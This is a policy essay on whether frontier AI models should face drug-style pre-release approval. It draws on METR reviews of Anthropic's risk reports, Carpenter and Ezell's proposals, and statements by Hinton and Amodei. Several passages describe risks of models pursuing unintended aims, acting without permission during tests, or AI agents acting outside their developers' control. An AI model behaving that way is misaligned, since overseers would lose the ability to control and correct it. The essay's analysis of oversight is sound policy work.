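Anthropic's *Risk Report* is the closest equivalent in AI to a drug company's safety dossier. It argues, claim by claim, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models is low. METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed two parts of it.

The first review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

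The FDA would probably refuse a drug on a review like that, because too little information about safety is itself a ground for refusal. The reviewers' main reason for reassurance will also weaken as models become more capable. But their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a regulator with more access might have found stronger evidence, or worse problems.

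METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the danger that AI could accelerate AI research beyond human control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. If a release had depended on that threshold, Anthropic and METR could have reached opposite decisions.

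Tests of AI models can also become less useful as the models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Drug trials don't have this problem, since survival works as well as a measure for the tenth heart drug as for the first.

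Supporters of approval can reply that drug testing was once poor too. The American law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but the government could not veto drugs before they were sold until 1938. The FDA's standards then developed over decades alongside pharmacology and statistics. Carpenter and Ezell expect lighter rules for AI, such as reporting duties, to give regulators knowledge they would need before running an approval system. They also recognize that waiting is risky, because a severe enough disaster might leave no chance to apply the lesson.

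Progress on the institutions has been slow. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal from OpenAI in June and found that it gave far less detail on the measurement methods, the thresholds and the bodies that would assess models than on the plan to override state laws. The institute concluded that most of what would make the system work "has yet to be built".

### Unknown probabilities

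Even good tests may not produce a probability. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which has a known probability, from uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot say how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone knows whether AI's dangers are risks in Knight's sense. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton said that the danger of losing control of AI was significant but that experts were guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

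Suppose the threshold formula implies that a regulator should approve a model only if its chance of being bad is below 1%. If one expert puts that chance at 0.1% and another at 10%, the first estimate supports approval and the second supports refusal. More calculation will not help unless the regulator has a reason to trust one expert over the other.

Under medicine law, the company bears the burden of proof, so its medicine is refused if the evidence is inconclusive. Drug companies can usually meet that burden by running another trial. But if no test could show that a frontier model's risk was small enough, the same rule would amount to a ban.

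Carpenter and Ezell also worry about harms that nobody has imagined. They cite what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. More capable models may create new ways to do harm, so past incidents are a poor guide to the harms they could cause. Carpenter and Ezell argue that anyone imagining such harms should also consider how people would respond to the threat, and they reject the idea that a regulator should refuse every model for which someone can describe a terrible outcome. Anthropic's framework for governments (2026) pairs duties on developers with public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. If that investment worked, the same model would become less dangerous.

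### Risks that spread to others

A medicine usually harms only the people who take it, so a regulator can limit the harm by withdrawing it. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 1,000, a regulator that notices after 10,000 people have taken it can stop at about ten cases. Some products already break this pattern, such as antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria, and Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI could break it much more severely. If a model helped someone release a self-spreading computer virus, one failure could harm millions of people, and withdrawing the model would not stop the virus.

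Small trials are therefore even less reassuring than the rule of three suggests, because the rule only gives an upper bound on how often a harm is likely to occur, and even one occurrence might be unacceptable.

A national regulator also cannot keep out a harm that spreads from abroad. An American who never takes an unapproved foreign drug is safe from it, but an attacker can use a foreign model against an American hospital. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that countries would need common minimum rules for AI far more than they do for medicines. They worry that strict countries would lose laboratories to lenient ones. The history of medicines gives some hope, because European regulators once demanded less evidence than the FDA but moved towards the American standard over time.

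### Development and testing that regulators can see

The FDA knows about a drug trial before it begins, because the company must apply for permission to give the drug to people. Hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians also take part, so a company would find it hard to hide a trial that went badly.

An AI developer can train a model, test it and discard the results without telling anyone. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways this could mislead a regulator. For example, the regulator might see the model but only some of the tests, or approve the original and never see a modified version. A regulator can solve part of this problem by sending people into the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team had, and gave up any veto over their conclusions, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限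 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Outsiders still see much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but readers cannot check them. A regulator could see the evidence in confidence, as the FDA sees manufacturing trade secrets.

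A frontier AI regulator would also need enough staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and they receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. Medicine regulators monitor less thoroughly after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of 85 trials that companies had promised when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments.

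### Enforcement against developers who do not apply

Unapproved drugs are hard to sell in quantity because insurers will not pay for them and most doctors will not prescribe them. But anybody with a suitable computer can run an unapproved model without going through any such gatekeeper, and a company could use one internally without the public knowing. *Certified Safe* puts this kind of unauthorized use first among its challenges.

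The best reply is that training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity and money, so cloud companies and regulators might notice a developer who had not applied. This would work less well against foreign governments, or if training became much cheaper. Large companies also have a reason to cooperate. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug company earns more from its new products than its old ones, so it wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge the next one. AI companies replace their products even faster, which should strengthen that incentive.

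### Harm before release

An abandoned drug is almost harmless, because it sits on a shelf and few people would want to steal it. An unreleased AI model can still do damage if the company uses it, if it acts without permission during a test, or if somebody steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A regulator that first examines the model when the company applies to release it may therefore be too late.

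Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes catastrophic harm from misalignment as unlikely in outside use compared with use inside the company. Anthropic's staff give a model access to valuable systems, and in July 2026 only they could use the company's most capable model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act outside their developers' control.

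Medicine law suggests an obvious solution, which is to add an earlier gate like the one before human trials. *Certified Safe* proposes a full sequence, borrowed mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts how its abilities will grow and shows that its security measures work. The regulator then decides whether to authorize training.
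2. During training, the regulator monitors progress and writes a list of requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment to meet each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the company may deploy it and which safety measures must continue.

The FDA can look at results from animals before a human trial, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a frontier model to be trained has no model to test. It has to rely on forecasts and on the developer's precautions. That makes this first gate more like the safety case that HSE requires for some hazardous sites than like a judgement of benefits and risks.

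### Recalling a model

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibacterial drug, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. The drug contained a chemical used in antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. By the time they had recovered the remaining 234 gallons, more than 100 people had died.

A company can recall an AI model much faster if the model runs only on servers it controls. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone in response to a government letter. A regulator could therefore reasonably approve such a model on less evidence, provided the harm it feared would stop when the model was switched off.

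Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. People can copy them without limit and remove the model's safeguards, and unlike the last doses of Makena, the copies never run out. A regulator that approves publication gives up its power to withdraw the model, so it should demand stronger evidence before approving publication than before allowing the developer to offer the same model as a service.

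### The dispute over approval in 2026

Hinton's call in October for FDA-style approval was mainly about putting the burden of proof on developers. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that he wants them to submit evidence for independent assessment before release, because companies now release models first and deal with problems later. He does not want to stop AI, which he considers too valuable in medicine, science and education. According to IT之家, he thinks there may be only a year or two before the situation is far worse, though he told his interviewer that this was a guess.

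Hinton's two positions are hard to reconcile. If experts are guessing at the odds of disaster, a developer can hardly prove that the odds are acceptable. He could reply that the developer should therefore have to wait, but then requiring approval might stop the most advanced AI after all.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the US Federal Aviation Administration as the example for AI regulation. In June, Amodei (2026) compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and argued that the government should block or reverse a release that does not meet high safety standards. An aircraft's designer has to show that it is safe enough to fly, but not that it is needed. A regulator that followed this approach would not weigh a frontier model's benefits at all. It would avoid the difficult job of adding them up, but it could not allow a risky model on the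 grounds that it is exceptionally useful.

In its own, milder summary of the proposal, Anthropic wants the government to have the power to "block or deter" releases that carry a significant risk of catastrophe. If officials had to establish that risk first, they would bear the burden of proof, as HSE does when it wants to ban an activity.

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for legislation that would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, though he still rejects a pause. His proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Anthropic could also benefit from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

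Critics of approval, including the Cato Institute, object that it is too slow for frontier AI. EMA takes roughly a year to evaluate a medicine, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, OpenAI would finish about four more versions while a regulator spent a year evaluating the first.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because users would still get each model eventually. If every version waited a year, users would always be a year behind, which is a serious loss when models improve quickly. A 30-day review would put them only a month behind. The delay would do more harm in cybersecurity, where defenders limited to approved models might face attackers using better ones from abroad.

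The other main objection is that a frontier model is a general-purpose tool. The FDA could remove Avastin's breast cancer indication and leave the drug on sale for colon cancer. A regulator that refuses a model because it can help with hacking also keeps it from translators and teachers. Safeguards that block dangerous requests can roughly substitute for an indication, but only if they work. Amodei accepts some of the critics' case. He writes that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and that Anthropic at first supported only disclosure rules because earlier legislation might have missed the real risks. He changed his mind after Mythos Preview showed what a model could do to cybersecurity.

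### Problems that an ALARP duty would share

Suppose that the law instead required AI developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Some of the same problems would remain.

| Problem | Medicine-style approval | ALARP duty |
|---|---|---|
| The model keeps changing | The approval may no longer match the product | The company must reconsider its safeguards after each change |
| One company develops the model and another deploys it | One applicant may not control the whole risk | Each company is responsible for what it can control |
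| Nobody can estimate the risk | The regulator refuses the model | The company adopts known precautions, but nobody can say when it has done enough |
| Nobody has imagined the harm | The regulator may still refuse for lack of evidence | The duty does not cover harm that the company could not reasonably foresee |
| The developer hides its work or is abroad | The regulator cannot act | The regulator cannot act |
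| The model does harm before release | A gate at release comes too late | The duty applies as soon as the activity creates a risk |
| The developer has published the weights | The regulator cannot withdraw the model | The developer can no longer reduce most of the risk |

The changing product, the split between developers and deployers, and harm before release therefore count mainly against copying medicine approval. ALARP applies to what a company does, so it needs no application date or definition of what counts as a new model. It would have required OpenAI to isolate its hacking tests properly even if the company never meant to release the agents it was testing.

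Neither approach can control hidden work or foreign developers. Secrecy may be a bigger problem under ALARP, because the company judges which measures are reasonable and an inspector usually checks afterwards. A drug company that withholds its test results gets no approval, whereas an AI developer under ALARP could release its model without disclosing its results unless an inspector asked for them.

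When tests are too poor to give a good estimate of risk, a medicine regulator tends to refuse too much, while an inspector enforcing ALARP may allow too much. HSE usually avoids needing such an estimate by comparing a company's precautions with accepted good practice, and some AI precautions, such as securing weights against theft, are worthwhile under almost any estimate of the danger. But the AI industry has little accepted good practice for keeping a highly capable model under control, and METR's October review suggests that Anthropic's methods could not yet provide it.
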